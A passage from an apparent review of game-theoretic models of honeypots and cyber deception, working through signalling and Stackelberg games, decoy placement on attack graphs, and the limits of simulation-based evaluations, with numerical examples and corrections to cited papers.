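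Game theorists classify the equilibria by how much a machine's appearance reveals. In a *separating* equilibrium, real machines and honeypots look different, so attackers can tell which is which. This game has no such equilibrium, because attackers would attack everything that looked real and the defender would gain by switching the appearances. In a *pooling* equilibrium, all machines look the same, so attackers keep their prior beliefs. In a *partially separating* equilibrium, the defender picks appearances at random, with different probabilities for real machines and honeypots, so a machine's appearance changes attackers' beliefs but leaves them uncertain.

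Suppose an attacker gains 10 from a real machine and loses 30 on a honeypot, and all machines look alike. If a share *h* of them are honeypots, an attack earns 10(1 − *h*) − 30*h* on average, which is positive only while *h* is below 25%. One honeypot for every three real machines is enough to deter every attack. The threshold is *G*/(*G* + *L*), where *G* is the attacker's gain and *L* is the loss, as in the game of Commey and colleagues. For an automated program that gains 10 but loses only 0.5, the threshold rises to 95%, and deterrence is practically hopeless.

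In *Deception by Design*, Pawlick and Zhu (2015) use Carroll and Grosu's payoffs to show how the defender's payoff changes at the threshold. The attacker gains 15 from attacking a real machine and loses 22 from attacking a honeypot. The defender gets 1 for each real machine left alone, 5 for each attack on a honeypot and −10 for each real machine compromised. When 40% of machines are honeypots, attackers attack everything and the defender's average payoff is −4. At 41%, they attack nothing and the payoff rises to about 0.6. Adding more honeypots beyond that lowers the payoff slightly, because a honeypot that nobody attacks gives the defender 0.

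The defender's best share of honeypots is barely enough to deter attackers, which makes it risky advice. At 41%, an attacker who attacks anyway loses only 0.17 on average, while the defender loses 4.4. Pawlick and Zhu warn about malicious attackers who would accept that small loss to harm the defender. As before, a small error about the attackers' payoffs can also leave the defender with too few honeypots to deter them. Adding extra honeypots would be safer, although no equilibrium calculation gives the right number to add.

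### Real machines that pretend to be honeypots

If attackers avoid machines that look like honeypots, a real machine can gain protection by looking like one. Rowe, Custy and Duong (2007), in *Defending Cyberspace with Fake Honeypots*, suggest planting the names of known honeypot tools on an ordinary computer, slowing its responses as if something were monitoring them, and moving most of its files elsewhere so that it seems little used.

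In their model, an attacker gives up on a machine when starting again on another would be a better use of time than finishing the job. Suppose scouting a machine takes 1 minute, breaking in takes 30, and a honeypot is worth a fifth as much to the attacker as a normal machine. An attacker who becomes 50% sure that the machine is a honeypot should leave if more than about 18 minutes of work remain. The clues therefore have to make the attacker that suspicious within the first 13 minutes or so. The model also assumes that one computer is as good as another, which is true for someone collecting machines for a botnet but not for a thief who wants one company's customer records.

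Fake honeypots work best while they are rare. When they make up 10% of machines, Rowe and colleagues calculate that checking for them is worthwhile for an attacker only if the check takes less than 0.43 minutes. At 50%, attackers should check. Rowe and colleagues also left obvious honeypot clues on a real honeypot and recorded alerts over 46 weeks. Attacks declined, but attackers may lose interest in any new machine after a few weeks, and the researchers call the results inconclusive.

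Disguising a machine doesn't reduce the defender's payoff in Carroll and Grosu's game. Çeker and colleagues (2016), whose model Pawlick and colleagues describe in their survey, added a deduction for each disguise, and separating equilibria reappeared. With the payoffs above, and before any deduction, disguising a real machine gains the defender at most 11 and disguising a honeypot gains at most 5. If the deduction is more than 11, the defender does better to leave every machine undisguised.

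### Attackers who test before they attack

Give the attacker in the 25% example a test that flags 80% of honeypots and 10% of real machines. Out of 100 machines, 25 are honeypots and the test misses 5 of them. It also leaves 67.5 of the 75 real machines unflagged. Only about 7% of unflagged machines are honeypots, so the attacker attacks all of them. To deter these attacks as well, the defender has to raise the share of honeypots among *unflagged* machines to 25%:

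$$\frac{h}{1-h}=\frac{G}{L}\cdot\frac{1-FPR}{1-TPR}=\frac{10}{30}\cdot\frac{0.9}{0.2}=1.5$$

The left side is the number of honeypots per real machine. It rises from 1/3 to 3/2, so 60% of all machines must be honeypots.

By this formula, the number of honeypots needed also depends on how realistic they are. The defender needs 0.6 honeypots per real machine if the test detects half of the honeypots, and 6 if it detects 95%. For deterrence, a crude decoy that is detected 95% of the time is therefore a good buy only if it costs less than a tenth as much as one that is detected half the time. Experiments with AI agents, covered later, have measured some detection rates.

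Pawlick and Zhu give a possible example of such a test. Certain processor instructions take longer on a virtual machine, where many honeypots run, so an attacker can time those instructions and flag any machine slower than a cutoff. But companies also run many real servers on virtual machines, so the test will flag those too.

Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2018), in *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence*, work out the general form. The attacker updates its belief first on the appearance *m* and then on the test result *e*:

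$$\mu(\theta\mid m,e)=\frac{\lambda(e\mid\theta,m)\,\sigma(m\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'}\lambda(e\mid\theta',m)\,\sigma(m\mid\theta')\,p(\theta')}$$

Here *θ* is the machine's type, *σ* is the defender's strategy for choosing appearances and *λ* is the probability of the test result. The test in this model flags any machine whose appearance doesn't match its type, and is equally accurate for honeypots that look real and real machines that look like honeypots. When every machine looks real, flagging mismatches is the same as detecting honeypots, so the 60% threshold still holds.

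Pawlick and colleagues divide the share of honeypots into five ranges, with boundaries at about 4%, 7%, 60% and 73% for the 80%/10% test and attacker payoffs of 10 and −30. Below 7%, there is an equilibrium in which the defender makes all machines look like honeypots and attackers attack everything, ignoring both the disguise and the test. Below 4%, making all machines look real is also an equilibrium. At 60% or more, attackers attack nothing if all machines look real, and at 73% or more they also attack nothing if all machines look like honeypots.

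There is no pooling equilibrium when between 7% and 60% of machines are honeypots. Suppose 25% are honeypots and every machine looks real. Attackers attack whatever the test does not flag, which is 90% of real machines and 20% of honeypots. If they left alone any machine that looked like a honeypot, the defender would make its real machines look like honeypots. If they attacked such machines, the defender would make its honeypots look like honeypots, because it wants them attacked. No response by attackers removes both incentives, even one that depends on the test result.

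The defender therefore randomises. When 25% of machines are honeypots, it makes real machines look like honeypots, and honeypots look real, 82% of the time. (The formula printed in the paper gives 89%, but its error rates seem to have been swapped with those of another case. The equilibrium requires attackers to be indifferent, and at 89% they would not be.) Attackers attack 82% of real machines and 18% of honeypots. These rates are the same at every honeypot share between 7% and 60%, so adding honeypots deters nobody until the share reaches 60%. Researchers could test this prediction by varying the share and counting attacks.

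The next table shows the defender's average payoff per machine against this attacker, using Carroll and Grosu's payoffs for the defender. It leaves out the cost of running honeypots.

| Honeypots | Attacks without a test | Defender's payoff | Attacks with the test | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Everything | −9.25 | Everything | −9.25 |
| 20% | Everything | −7.0 | 82% of real machines, 18% of honeypots | −6.2 |
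| 30% | Nothing | 0.7 | 82% of real machines, 18% of honeypots | −5.3 |
| 65% | Nothing | 0.35 | Nothing | 0.35 |

The test ruins the defender's deterrence when honeypots make up 30% of the network, but at 20% it helps the defender because it leads attackers to avoid some real machines they would otherwise attack. Pawlick and Zhu found the same effect in their own example at roughly 30% to 40% honeypots.

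Whether the defender mostly lies or mostly tells the truth depends on whether the test's true and false positive rates add up to more than 100%. With a true positive rate of 80% and honeypots making up 25% of machines, real machines look like honeypots 80% of the time in equilibrium if the false positive rate is 19%, but only 21% of the time if it is 21%. No defender knows an attacker's error rates that precisely, so the equilibrium is a poor guide to disguising machines. But the share of real machines attacked hardly changes, from about 80% in the first case to 79% in the second, so attack counts are a much better test of the theory than appearances.

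### Attackers in disguise

An attacker can also control how it appears to the defender. *Deceptive Attack and Defense Game in Honeypot-Enabled Networks for the Internet of Things* (La, Quek and colleagues, 2016) models attackers who choose between openly suspicious activity and activity that seems normal. The defender does not know whether a visitor is an attacker or a user, and can use honeypots to trap attackers. In the model, both sides use deception when the proportion of active attackers is above a threshold. If the proportion is below that threshold, the defender can randomise and still keep the attackers' success rate low.

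La and colleagues analysed both a single encounter and a repeated game, in which the defender can learn from a visitor's past behaviour. Suppose 5% of visitors are attackers, and that attackers do something suspicious on 20% of their visits while ordinary users do so on 2%. One suspicious visit raises the probability that a visitor is an attacker from 5% to 34%. About eleven normal-looking visits then bring it back down to 5%. Attackers who never do anything suspicious give the defender no evidence against them, but they give up whatever those actions would have achieved. They may instead behave well for weeks and strike just before they leave, when their reputation no longer matters.

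Attackers also learn from repetition. An intruder who recognises a honeypot will avoid it next time and may tell others, so a disguise loses value with use. The defender can respond by exploiting what attackers expect. In a multi-period game by Zhuang and colleagues (2010), also covered in the survey by Pawlick and colleagues, defenders often deceived attackers by imitating a different type of defender. Zhuang's paper is about homeland security in general and barely mentions computers.

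### The best share of honeypots, and whether players can learn their way to it

A busy web server is hard to disguise as idle, so *Optimal Honeypot Ratio and Convergent Fictitious-Play Learning in Signaling Games* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) treats the proportion of real machines that look active as fixed. The defender chooses only the number of honeypots and how often they look active. An active honeypot costs more to run but collects more information when attacked. The model is intended for networks that control physical equipment, such as those in power grids and factories.

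Each share of honeypots gives exactly one equilibrium, except at two boundary values. In the paper's first example, half of the real machines look active. Below 12% honeypots, attackers attack everything. Between 12% and 28%, they attack every inactive machine and 90% of active ones. Above 28%, they leave inactive machines alone and attack 80% of active ones. The attack rates do not change within a range, so each extra honeypot changes the defender's payoff by the same amount until the next boundary. The best share is therefore always at one of the two boundaries. In this example, it is just above 28%, where the defender's payoff per real machine is −17.9, compared with −30 without honeypots.

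In the second example, 85% of real machines look active. Xu and colleagues recommend about 18% honeypots. At that share, attackers attack everything, the honeypots' only benefit is the information they collect, and the payoff is −33.5. By the paper's own equations, a share just above 23.5% gives a better payoff of −28.7. According to the paper, the lower share becomes better at 79% active machines, but the two payoff formulas printed for this example never cross, even at 100%. This error invalidates the recommendation but not the general result about boundaries.

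To examine whether real players would reach such an equilibrium, Xu and colleagues use *fictitious play*, a simple model of learning in which each player assumes that its opponent will keep choosing actions with the same frequencies as in the past, and picks the best reply. They prove that the frequencies converge to the equilibrium as long as the defender keeps the share slightly away from the boundary and the proportion of active machines avoids one particular value. The proof relies on the defender having only two strategies. Fictitious play always converges in games of that size, apart from degenerate cases, but it can cycle forever in larger games.

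In the first simulation, the attack rates took about 10,000 rounds to settle. Few intruders get 10,000 tries at one network, though a group that pools its records might. In the second simulation, the text reports that attackers left inactive machines alone, but in the stated equilibrium they attack all of them. This may be an error in the text, but as written it contradicts the claim of convergence.

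The simulated attackers also start with a large advantage, because they know the share of honeypots and how often real machines look active. They only have to learn how often honeypots look active, which they can work out from how often machines look active overall. A real attacker would have to estimate all three, usually without finding out which machines were honeypots.

### Several equilibria and unexpected signals

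The simplest honeypot game has several equilibria. The defender can make all machines look real or make them all look like honeypots, and the attacks are the same either way. In other signalling games, the equilibrium matters much more. Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2019), in *Deterrence and Cheap Talk*, analysed a defender who signals its ability to retaliate but cannot be sure who attacked. The signals deter attacks in some equilibria, but in another the defender gains by inducing more attacks. Unless something else selects the equilibrium, the theory can't be used to forecast whether a new signal will reduce attacks.

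Unexpected signals often create multiple equilibria. Suppose that 10% of networks are full of honeypots and that attackers avoid any network they think has more than a 25% chance of being full of them. Deterring an attack is worth 5 to the owner. A convincing public notice about honeypots costs 1 for a network that has them and 6 for one that must fake the evidence. In one equilibrium, networks with honeypots publish notices and attackers avoid them. In another, attackers assume that any notice is a bluff, so nobody publishes one. Bayes' rule doesn't restrict this belief because no notice ever appears in that equilibrium.

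Economists have proposed *refinements*, extra conditions that rule out implausible beliefs. One of the best known, the intuitive criterion, eliminates the second equilibrium. Even if a notice deterred every attack, a network without honeypots would lose 6 and gain only 5 by publishing it. Attackers should therefore conclude that a notice is genuine, and networks with honeypots should publish. This argument works only if sending the signal reduces the two types' payoffs by different amounts. It also requires attackers to work out what a stranger could gain from a message they have never seen before, which is demanding.

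Learning models assume less reasoning by the players. Xu and colleagues cite work by Fudenberg and He in which large populations play a signalling game repeatedly. Senders experiment with different signals, and receivers respond based on how often they have seen each outcome. The sender types with the most to gain from a signal try it most often, so receivers form their beliefs about rare signals from experience. Only some equilibria survive in the long run. Learning of this kind about honeypot notices would require attackers to see many notices and then find out which were genuine.

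### Attackers who do not know how many honeypots there are

Deterrence depends on the share of machines that attackers believe are honeypots, and the 25% and 60% thresholds assume that this belief is correct. If 30% of machines are honeypots but attackers think it is 5%, they will attack everything, and the defender will get plenty of alerts but no deterrence. If they believe it is 30%, the defender may not need any honeypots until someone discovers the true share. Rowe and colleagues suggested spreading stories about fake honeypots for this reason. A test of the forecast therefore has to measure attackers' beliefs as well as their attacks, since a failure to deter could mean that the theory is wrong or that attackers misjudged the share.

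Attackers may also reason badly about the evidence. *Game of travesty* (Hu and Zhu, 2023) models an insider whose judgement, unlike a rational Bayesian's, depends on how and in what order information arrives. In the model, the defender adds messages designed to exploit these biases, and they make the insider worse at recognising decoys even though the underlying network traffic stays the same.

The defender can also deal with uncertainty about the share by committing to a policy that attackers can observe. In a network of 100 machines with 20 honeypots, attackers who gain 10 from attacking a real machine and lose 30 from attacking a honeypot will attack all 100 if the machines look alike. If the defender instead commits to making all 20 honeypots and 59 of the 80 real machines look idle, and the other 21 real machines look busy, just over 25% of the idle-looking machines are honeypots. Attackers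 then avoid that whole group, including its 59 real machines, and attack only the 21 busy-looking ones. With Carroll and Grosu's payoffs, the defender's average payoff improves from −7 to about −1.5.

This plan fails without commitment because the defender would be tempted to make the last 21 real machines look idle too. Attackers would expect this and attack everything again. Commitment also removes the problem of arbitrary beliefs, because attackers can calculate from the policy what each appearance means.

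Shahin, Maghanaki and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating Synthetic Cyber Deception Strategies Under Uncertainty via Game Theory Approach*, measure what decoys are worth in a game where the defender commits to a strategy and the attacker examines machines with an imperfect detector. They define the *value of deception* as the defender's equilibrium payoff with decoys minus its payoff in an otherwise identical game without them. The *price of transparency* is how much the defender loses as the true state of the network becomes slightly easier to observe. They also vary how rational the attacker is, using a quantal response model, and find that this changes the recommended number of decoys. All of their experiments are computational.

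Commitment helps only if attackers can learn the policy and have reason to believe it. An intruder who studies the network long enough to learn the policy might also learn which machines are decoys.

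## Theory: where to place honeypots when attackers can study the defence

Most models of honeypot placement are Stackelberg games, in which the defender commits to a strategy first. The idea comes from physical security. A thief who watches an airport for a month learns how often the police check each entrance, but not which one they will check tomorrow. *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games* (Guo, Gan and colleagues, 2018) mentions systems built on this model for Los Angeles airport and the US Federal Air Marshals.

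A detector on a satellite shares limited computing power with the satellite's mission, so an efficient schedule runs it hardest when the processor has capacity to spare. In *STARDIS*, Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out that an attacker can learn this schedule and strike when surveillance is low. In their model, the defender commits to a rule for sending misleading signals in the satellite's telemetry. The rule limits how far the signals can depart from the truth, so that they stay credible.

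The comparison with airports is weaker for honeypots because defenders hide them. Anyone can watch an airport and count the patrols, but an intruder learns how often defenders use a decoy to protect a server mainly by running into one or hearing from someone who has.

### Two servers and one honeypot

Suppose a company has two servers and one honeypot. Each night the defender puts the honeypot in front of one server, and an attacker who goes for that server hits the honeypot and gains nothing. The first server is worth 10 to the attacker and the second is worth 4. If the defender guards the first with probability *c*, attacking it earns 10(1 − *c*) on average, and attacking the second earns 4*c*. The two are equal when

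$$10(1-c)=4c\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad c=\tfrac{5}{7}\approx 71\%$$

Now suppose the defender loses 12 if the attacker steals from the first server and 2 if it steals from the second. The defender can guard the first server often enough that the attacker chooses the second.

| Chance of guarding the first server | Expected loss if the attacker picks the first | Expected loss if the attacker picks the second | Attacker's best choice |
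|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3.60 | 1.40 | First |
| 5/7 | 3.43 | 1.43 | Either |
| 75% | 3.00 | 1.50 | Second |
| 6/7 | 1.71 | 1.71 | Second |

If the defender guards the first server with probability 5/7, the attacker expects 2.86 from either server. The usual convention, called a *strong Stackelberg equilibrium*, is that an indifferent attacker picks the server that is better for the defender. The defender then chooses 5/7 and expects to lose 1.43. The expected loss rises to 2.43 if the attacker splits evenly between the servers, and to 3.43 if the attacker always picks the first.

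This generous assumption has a mathematical purpose. If indifferent attackers always picked the worst option for the defender, this game would have no best strategy. Guarding the first server 72% of the time gives a loss of 1.44, and moving closer to 5/7 (about 71.4%) lowers the loss further, but at exactly 5/7 it jumps to 3.43. Researchers therefore compute the solution at 5/7 and argue that a defender can get almost the same result by guarding the first server slightly more often than that.

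Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) show in *Pure or Unstable* that, for almost all payoffs, the best commitment is unique, and if it involves randomising, the attacker has another equally good reply that leaves the defender worse off. Zero-sum games are exempt, because replies that are equally good for the attacker are equally bad for the defender. A strategy near the best commitment can still secure almost the full value, but they warn against choosing one too close to it. At 72%, an attacker who picks the first server by mistake gives up only 0.08 and raises the defender's loss from 1.44 to 3.36.

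As in the honeypot game of Commey and colleagues, a small error about the attacker's payoffs can greatly increase the defender's loss. If the first server is worth 11 to the attacker, the threshold rises to 73%, and a defender who guards that server with probability 72% falls below it. Guarding it with probability 6/7 removes this risk, because the expected loss is then 1.71 whichever server the attacker picks. Perfect information would reduce that loss by at most 0.29.

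Sometimes the defender cannot make the small shift. Guo and colleagues give an example with four targets and one guard, who can cover the targets only in certain fixed groups. Under the usual convention, the predicted loss is 1/3. But every small change to the strategy makes the attacker prefer a target that the defender would rather protect, and the best of these changes gives a loss of about 2/3. A quite different strategy limits the loss to close to 1/2. Honeypot placement can be constrained in a similar way, because a decoy at a junction guards everything behind it, and the defender cannot reduce the protection of one server there without also reducing it for the others.

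If the attacker has not studied the defence, the defender in the two-server game should still guard the first server with probability 5/7. In the Nash equilibrium, the attacker picks that server one time in seven and the expected loss is 1.71. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014) show in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* that, in a broad class of security games, the best commitment is also an equilibrium strategy against attackers who have observed nothing, so the defender need not know how much they have seen. The result can fail when one attacker can hit several targets.

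### How valuable a decoy should look

In the two-server game, the defender chooses only where to put the honeypot, but a defender can also choose what it appears to contain. *Game Theoretic Model of Strategic Honeypot Selection in Computer Networks* (Píbil, Lisý and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of a network with servers worth 4 and 3. The defender could make a honeypot look like a server worth 5, and a naive attacker would attack it. A more careful attacker might suspect a trap and attack the server worth 4 instead. Even an attacker who picks one of the three machines at random expects to gain 2.33.

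In the *honeypot selection game*, the values of the real servers are drawn at random from a distribution that both sides know. The defender sees these values and adds a fixed number of honeypots, giving each an apparent value. The attacker sees the full list of values, knows how many honeypots it contains, and picks one machine. The attacker gains that machine's value if it is real and nothing otherwise, and the defender loses what the attacker gains.

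The smallest version of the game has one honeypot and one real server, which is worth 1 or 2 with equal probability. Without the honeypot, the attacker gains 1.5 on average. If the honeypot always looks like a server worth 2, an attacker who sees a 1 and a 2 knows that the 1 is real and gains 1. An attacker who sees two 2s has an even chance of gaining 2, so the expected gain is again 1. The defender does best by copying the real server, which leaves the attacker to guess between two identical machines and cuts the expected gain to 0.75.

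Píbil and colleagues computed equilibria for games with five real servers, four levels of value and up to five honeypots. In equilibrium, the defender randomises which servers the honeypots imitate, usually choosing valuable ones and very rarely the least valuable. With more honeypots, a larger share of them imitate less valuable servers. A defender who gives every honeypot the highest value gains almost nothing from a second one. Because the game is zero-sum, the equilibrium strategy also limits the defender's expected loss, as long as each server is worth the same to both sides.

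A second version lets the attacker probe machines before choosing one. In the signalling game of Carroll and Grosu, the defender controls what a probe shows, so a rational attacker ignores it. In this version, each probe correctly identifies a real server 90% of the time and a honeypot 70% of the time. If half of the machines that look alike are honeypots, one "real" result raises the probability that a machine is real from 50% to 75%, and three in a row raise it to 96%. The 96% figure assumes that errors in repeated probes of the same machine are independent. But a honeypot that passes a test because it runs the right software will pass it again, so repeating the test adds no information. *Game-theoretic Foundations for the Strategic Use of Honeypots in Network Security* (Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2015) presents both versions and a third model that covers multi-step attacks.

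Gould and Vamvoudakis (2025), in *A Novel Framework for Honey-X Deception in Zero-Sum Games*, let the defender alter the apparent payoffs of real targets as well, up to a limit that both sides know. They prove that an attacker who wants the best worst-case guarantee should act as if the false payoffs were true. But a defender who wants a guarantee against every possible attacker gains nothing from deception, because an attacker might happen to choose well anyway. In this model, deception therefore helps only if the defender can predict how attackers will respond.

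### Attacks that take several steps

Most intruders need several steps to reach a valuable server. An *attack graph* lists the steps open to them, such as exploiting a flaw in a web server to reach the database behind it. *Case Studies of Network Defense with Attack Graph Games* (Durkota, Lisý and colleagues, 2016) adds honeypots to such graphs by duplicating existing machines. In its model, the attacker knows part of the network and has prior beliefs about the rest.

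One case study uses a simplified model of a television company's network from a Swedish cybersecurity exercise. The attacker wants control of a studio computer worth 1,000 and loses 200 if it touches a honeypot. With two honeypots, the defender should make both of them copies of the studio computer. With three, it should randomise between two sets of decoys. A computer called "adtv" offers a convenient way in. The attacker's best reply is to use this route when it sees two such computers, even though one is a honeypot, and to avoid it when it sees only one.

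This is because a defender whose network had no such computer would often add one as a decoy. A single one is therefore a honeypot with probability 65%, compared with 50% when there are two. The company benefits from what it would have done with a different network, which an attacker cannot learn by watching that company. The attacker has to work out the defender's whole plan, or know how decoys are placed across many similar companies.

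### The Park and Dagher model

Park and Dagher (2025), in *Adaptive Honeypot Allocation in Multi-Attacker Networks via Bayesian Stackelberg Games*, put several attackers on one network at once and let the defender move the honeypots as it learns about them. Each node of the graph is a machine or service. To move from one node to the next, an attacker needs a suitable exploit, and each exploit has a cost that represents effort and risk. A node is worth more to both sides the closer it is to a target:

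$$V(v)=\sum_{T}\alpha^{\,\text{distance}(v,T)}\,\text{Value}(T)$$

In the paper's 15-node example, *α* is 0.4, so a target worth 20 adds 8 to the value of a node one step away, 3.2 at two steps and 1.28 at three. Placing a honeypot lowers the defender's payoff by 3, but the defender gains the node's value if an attacker enters it. If an attacker reaches an unguarded node, the defender loses that node's value. Unless other targets are also close, a honeypot three steps from this target is not worth placing, even if an attacker is certain to pass through that node.

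An attacker's type consists of its target and its set of exploits. The example has eight exploits, costing from 1 to 9. A low-skilled attacker has four of them, none costing more than 3, while a high-skilled attacker has all eight. Each attacker's attack graph contains only the connections that attacker can cross. For example, a low-skilled attacker cannot cross a connection that requires an exploit costing 4 or 5.

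The defender has a budget of honeypots and chooses a probability $x_d$ for each possible placement *d*. An integer programme, a type of optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, finds the best probabilities. For each combination *a* of attackers' paths, a variable $z_a$ is 1 if the attackers use that combination and 0 otherwise. Exactly one combination can have the value 1. With *β* as a very large number, the programme is

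$$\max\ U\quad\text{subject to}\quad U\le\sum_d x_d R_D(d,a)+\beta(1-z_a)$$

$$\sum_d x_d R_i(d,a)+\beta(1-z_a)\ \ge\ \sum_d x_d R_i(d,a_i',a_{-i})$$

The first constraint sets the defender's payoff *U* according to the chosen combination. The second requires that no attacker *i* can gain by switching to another path $a_i'$ while the others keep theirs. For combinations the attackers do not use, the large number makes both constraints irrelevant. The solver picks the paths as well as the placement, so it breaks every tie in the defender's favour. For the two servers above, it would return 5/7 and a loss of 1.43.

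A more serious problem is that the formulas as printed average each attacker's payoffs over its possible types and then find one best path for the average, as if attackers did not know their own skills and targets. Suppose half of the attackers value the two servers at 10 and 4, and the other half at 4 and 10. Both servers are worth 7 on average, so under the programme's solution the defender would guard each half of the time, with a predicted attack on the second and a loss of 1. But each type would attack the server it values more, and the defender would lose 3.5. If the programme lets each type choose its own target, the defender again guards the first server 5/7 of the time and loses 1.43.

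The defender starts by assigning equal probability to each attacker type. After each round, it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, using alerts from a detector, and solves the programme again. If the detector reports an exploit that low-skilled attackers do not have, the probability that the attacker is low-skilled falls to zero, and the defender can stop guarding the paths that only low-skilled attackers would take.

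### What the model grants the defender

Park and Dagher report that the method stops attackers within a few rounds of simulation, but the model makes the defender's job easier in several ways. The attackers know the whole network except the honeypots. This helps them find short paths, but it also makes them predictable, because the defender can calculate the same paths. A real intruder has to explore and may take a path the defender would not predict. In the paper's equilibrium, the attackers weigh the risk of honeypots, but in its description of the simulation they take the path with the lowest exploit cost, regardless of the defence.

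In this model, a honeypot occupies a node and immediately catches everyone who enters it. Real decoys are usually extra machines that an intruder can pass by. In the model of Durkota and colleagues, duplicating a machine once gives the attacker a 50% chance of choosing the real one, whereas here the attacker would have no chance. The attacker here also cannot recognise a honeypot by probing, although it can in the selection game.

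The defender also knows how likely each type is to produce each alert, and the model has no legitimate users who might trigger false alerts. If a type's probability can fall to zero, one wrong alert could permanently rule out the true type, because Bayes' rule can never raise a probability from zero. Suppose instead that the detector wrongly reports the advanced exploit for 5% of low-skilled attackers and correctly reports it for 50% of attackers at each of the other two skill levels. The probability of a low-skilled attacker then falls from 33% to about 5% after such a report, and later evidence can raise it again. Park and Dagher acknowledge that they leave out partial observability and previously unknown exploits.

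### Misleading an attacker who is already moving

The defender in that model learns about the attackers, but the attackers learn nothing from the defender's moves. *Asymmetric-Information Resource Allocation Games* (Pan, Guan and colleagues, 2026) studies the opposite case. In its *deceptive resource allocation game*, the defender knows which of several assets is real, and the attacker does not. At each step, the attacker moves across a map while the defender sends resources to one asset. The attacker sees which asset receives them, so protecting the real asset also helps reveal it.

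Their example is a 4 × 4 grid with two assets. Asset 0 is the real one with probability 20%, and Asset 1 with probability 80%. The defender gains 1 each time it reinforces the real asset before the attacker reaches either of them, and loses 25 if the attacker reaches the real one. In equilibrium, the defender's first resources go to Asset 0 with probability 71% if it is real and 16% if it is a decoy. An attacker who sees this happen updates its belief:

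$$P(\text{Asset 0 is real})=\frac{0.2\times 0.71}{0.2\times 0.71+0.8\times 0.16}\approx 53\%$$

In one line of play, the defender then keeps reinforcing Asset 0 whether or not it is real, so the attacker learns nothing more. When the attacker reaches a fork between the two assets, its belief about which is real makes both directions equally attractive. The defender's average payoff is −16.68, compared with −20.6 if the attacker knew the real asset from the start, an improvement of 19%.

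This is useful advice if attackers draw conclusions from what they see, but it is a weak forecast. An attacker who ignores all the signals and attacks the asset with the higher prior does exactly as well against this defender, so observing such an attacker would not show that anyone was following the equilibrium. The defender could exploit this attacker by always reinforcing the real asset, which would raise the defender's payoff to −16.

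The technical advance is that Pan and colleagues solve the game with a linear programme, a type of problem that computers handle well. The difficulty is that the attacker's belief depends on the defender's earlier choices, so the equations multiply unknown probabilities together. They replace these products with single variables. For each type *θ* and history *h*, $z_h^\theta(v)$ combines the prior probability of the type with the probabilities of the defender's choices and any chance events so far, including the next choice *v*. The constraints on these variables are linear, and dividing recovers the strategy:

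$$\tau_h^\theta(v)=\frac{z_h^\theta(v)}{\sum_{w}z_h^\theta(w)}$$

Earlier linear programmes of this kind applied only when the informed player controlled everything its opponent observed. This one also applies when the history depends on the attacker's own movements, and it allows any number of assets.

### Why large games are hard to compute

A linear programme can be solved quickly for its size, but the one Pan and colleagues use can be very large. It needs variables for every possible history, and the number of histories grows exponentially with the number of steps. On a grid with two assets and up to four moves per step, each step can branch in eight ways, so ten steps could produce about a billion histories, although many games end sooner.

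In the selection game, ten machines, each with one of four levels of value, give at most about a million ordered lists. Ignoring the order reduces this to 286, but probing makes the game larger again. If an attacker can make three probes, each aimed at one of four kinds of server and returning one of two results, each list leads to at least 512 sequences of probes and results.

Placing honeypots on a graph is also hard to compute because the number of possible placements grows quickly. There are about 79 million ways to place up to five honeypots on 100 nodes, and about 255 billion ways to place exactly five on 500 nodes. If each of two attackers has 1,000 possible paths, the integer programme also needs a million variables for the combinations of paths. Park and Dagher divide the network into layers by distance and solve the layers in turn. They report run times of about a second for 500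 nodes, but the combined solution may not be the best for the whole network.

Durkota and colleagues note that finding the defender's Stackelberg strategy in their game is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. They approximate the strategy for larger networks, and the result can still be worth following.

The forecast is less reliable, because the attacker's task of finding the best attack plan on a graph is also NP-hard. An intruder can follow an equilibrium it cannot compute only if experience leads it to the same plan.

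## Simulation studies: what they test and what they leave untested

Researchers usually evaluate these games by simulation. They write the network, the defender and the attacker as formulas, play the game many times on a computer and record the payoffs. *Game-Theoretic and Machine Learning-based Approaches for Defensive Deception* (Zhu, Anwar and colleagues, 2021) groups the studies it surveys by test method. It lists 43 references under simulation, ten under real systems or human participants, three under emulation and two under probability models. Of the ten, only two concern game-theoretic techniques, and four study spam and fake accounts on social networks. For the game-theoretic techniques, the most common measure of success was a player's utility, which is a number the researchers assign.

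Newer reviews reach similar conclusions. Collins, Xu and Brown (2024), in *Game-Theoretic Cybersecurity*, reviewed 80 papers and found that most assume players know each other's payoffs. Their review does not cover validation against real-world data, because how to measure the parameters is still an open problem. *Honeyquest* (2024) notes that researchers have evaluated decoy-placement strategies in simulations or in studies with students. Aradi, Bottyan and colleagues (2025) find that there is no consensus on how to evaluate honeypots and that many evaluations are ad hoc. *Bi-Level Game-Theoretic Planning of Cyber Deception for Cognitive Arbitrage* (2025) calls decoys promising in theory and simulation but questionable against human attackers, who adapt and have their own biases.

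### Four questions to ask of a simulation

A simulation can test only what its programmers did not decide in advance. To identify what it tested, a reader can ask where the payoffs came from, whether the simulated attacker responds to the defence, whether a competent defender might use the baseline, and what result would have counted against the model.

In *Evaluating Deception and Moving Target Defense with Network Attack Simulation*, Reti, Elzer and colleagues (2023) put up to ten honeypots in a simulated network with three valuable machines. Their three attackers follow fixed rules. One scans the whole network before attacking, another scans and attacks one machine at a time, and the third tries its exploits on every machine without scanning. Every exploit works, no attacker tries to recognise honeypots, and an attacker who breaks into a single honeypot loses the game. The chance that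 an attacker wins fell from 100% to below 40% with two honeypots, below 20% with eight and below 10% with ten.

Most of these results follow from simple probability. If an attacker breaks into machines in random order and there are two honeypots, it reaches a valuable machine before a honeypot with probability 3/5, and takes all three valuable machines before hitting a honeypot with probability 1/10. Reti and colleagues gave the attacker the first goal in half of their runs and the second in the other half, so the average is 35%. The same calculation gives 14% for eight honeypots and 12% for ten. The simulation also changed the machines' addresses at intervals, which may explain why its last figure is a little lower than the calculated one. The simulation could not plausibly have shown that honeypots fail, because its rules gave attackers no way to avoid them.

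### Attackers who attack at fixed rates

Commey and colleagues tested their honeypot game by simulating days of network traffic that contained more legitimate events than attacks. They chose the payoffs by judgement. For example, they set the cost of a honeypot at 2 because it "should be relatively inexpensive compared to attack costs".

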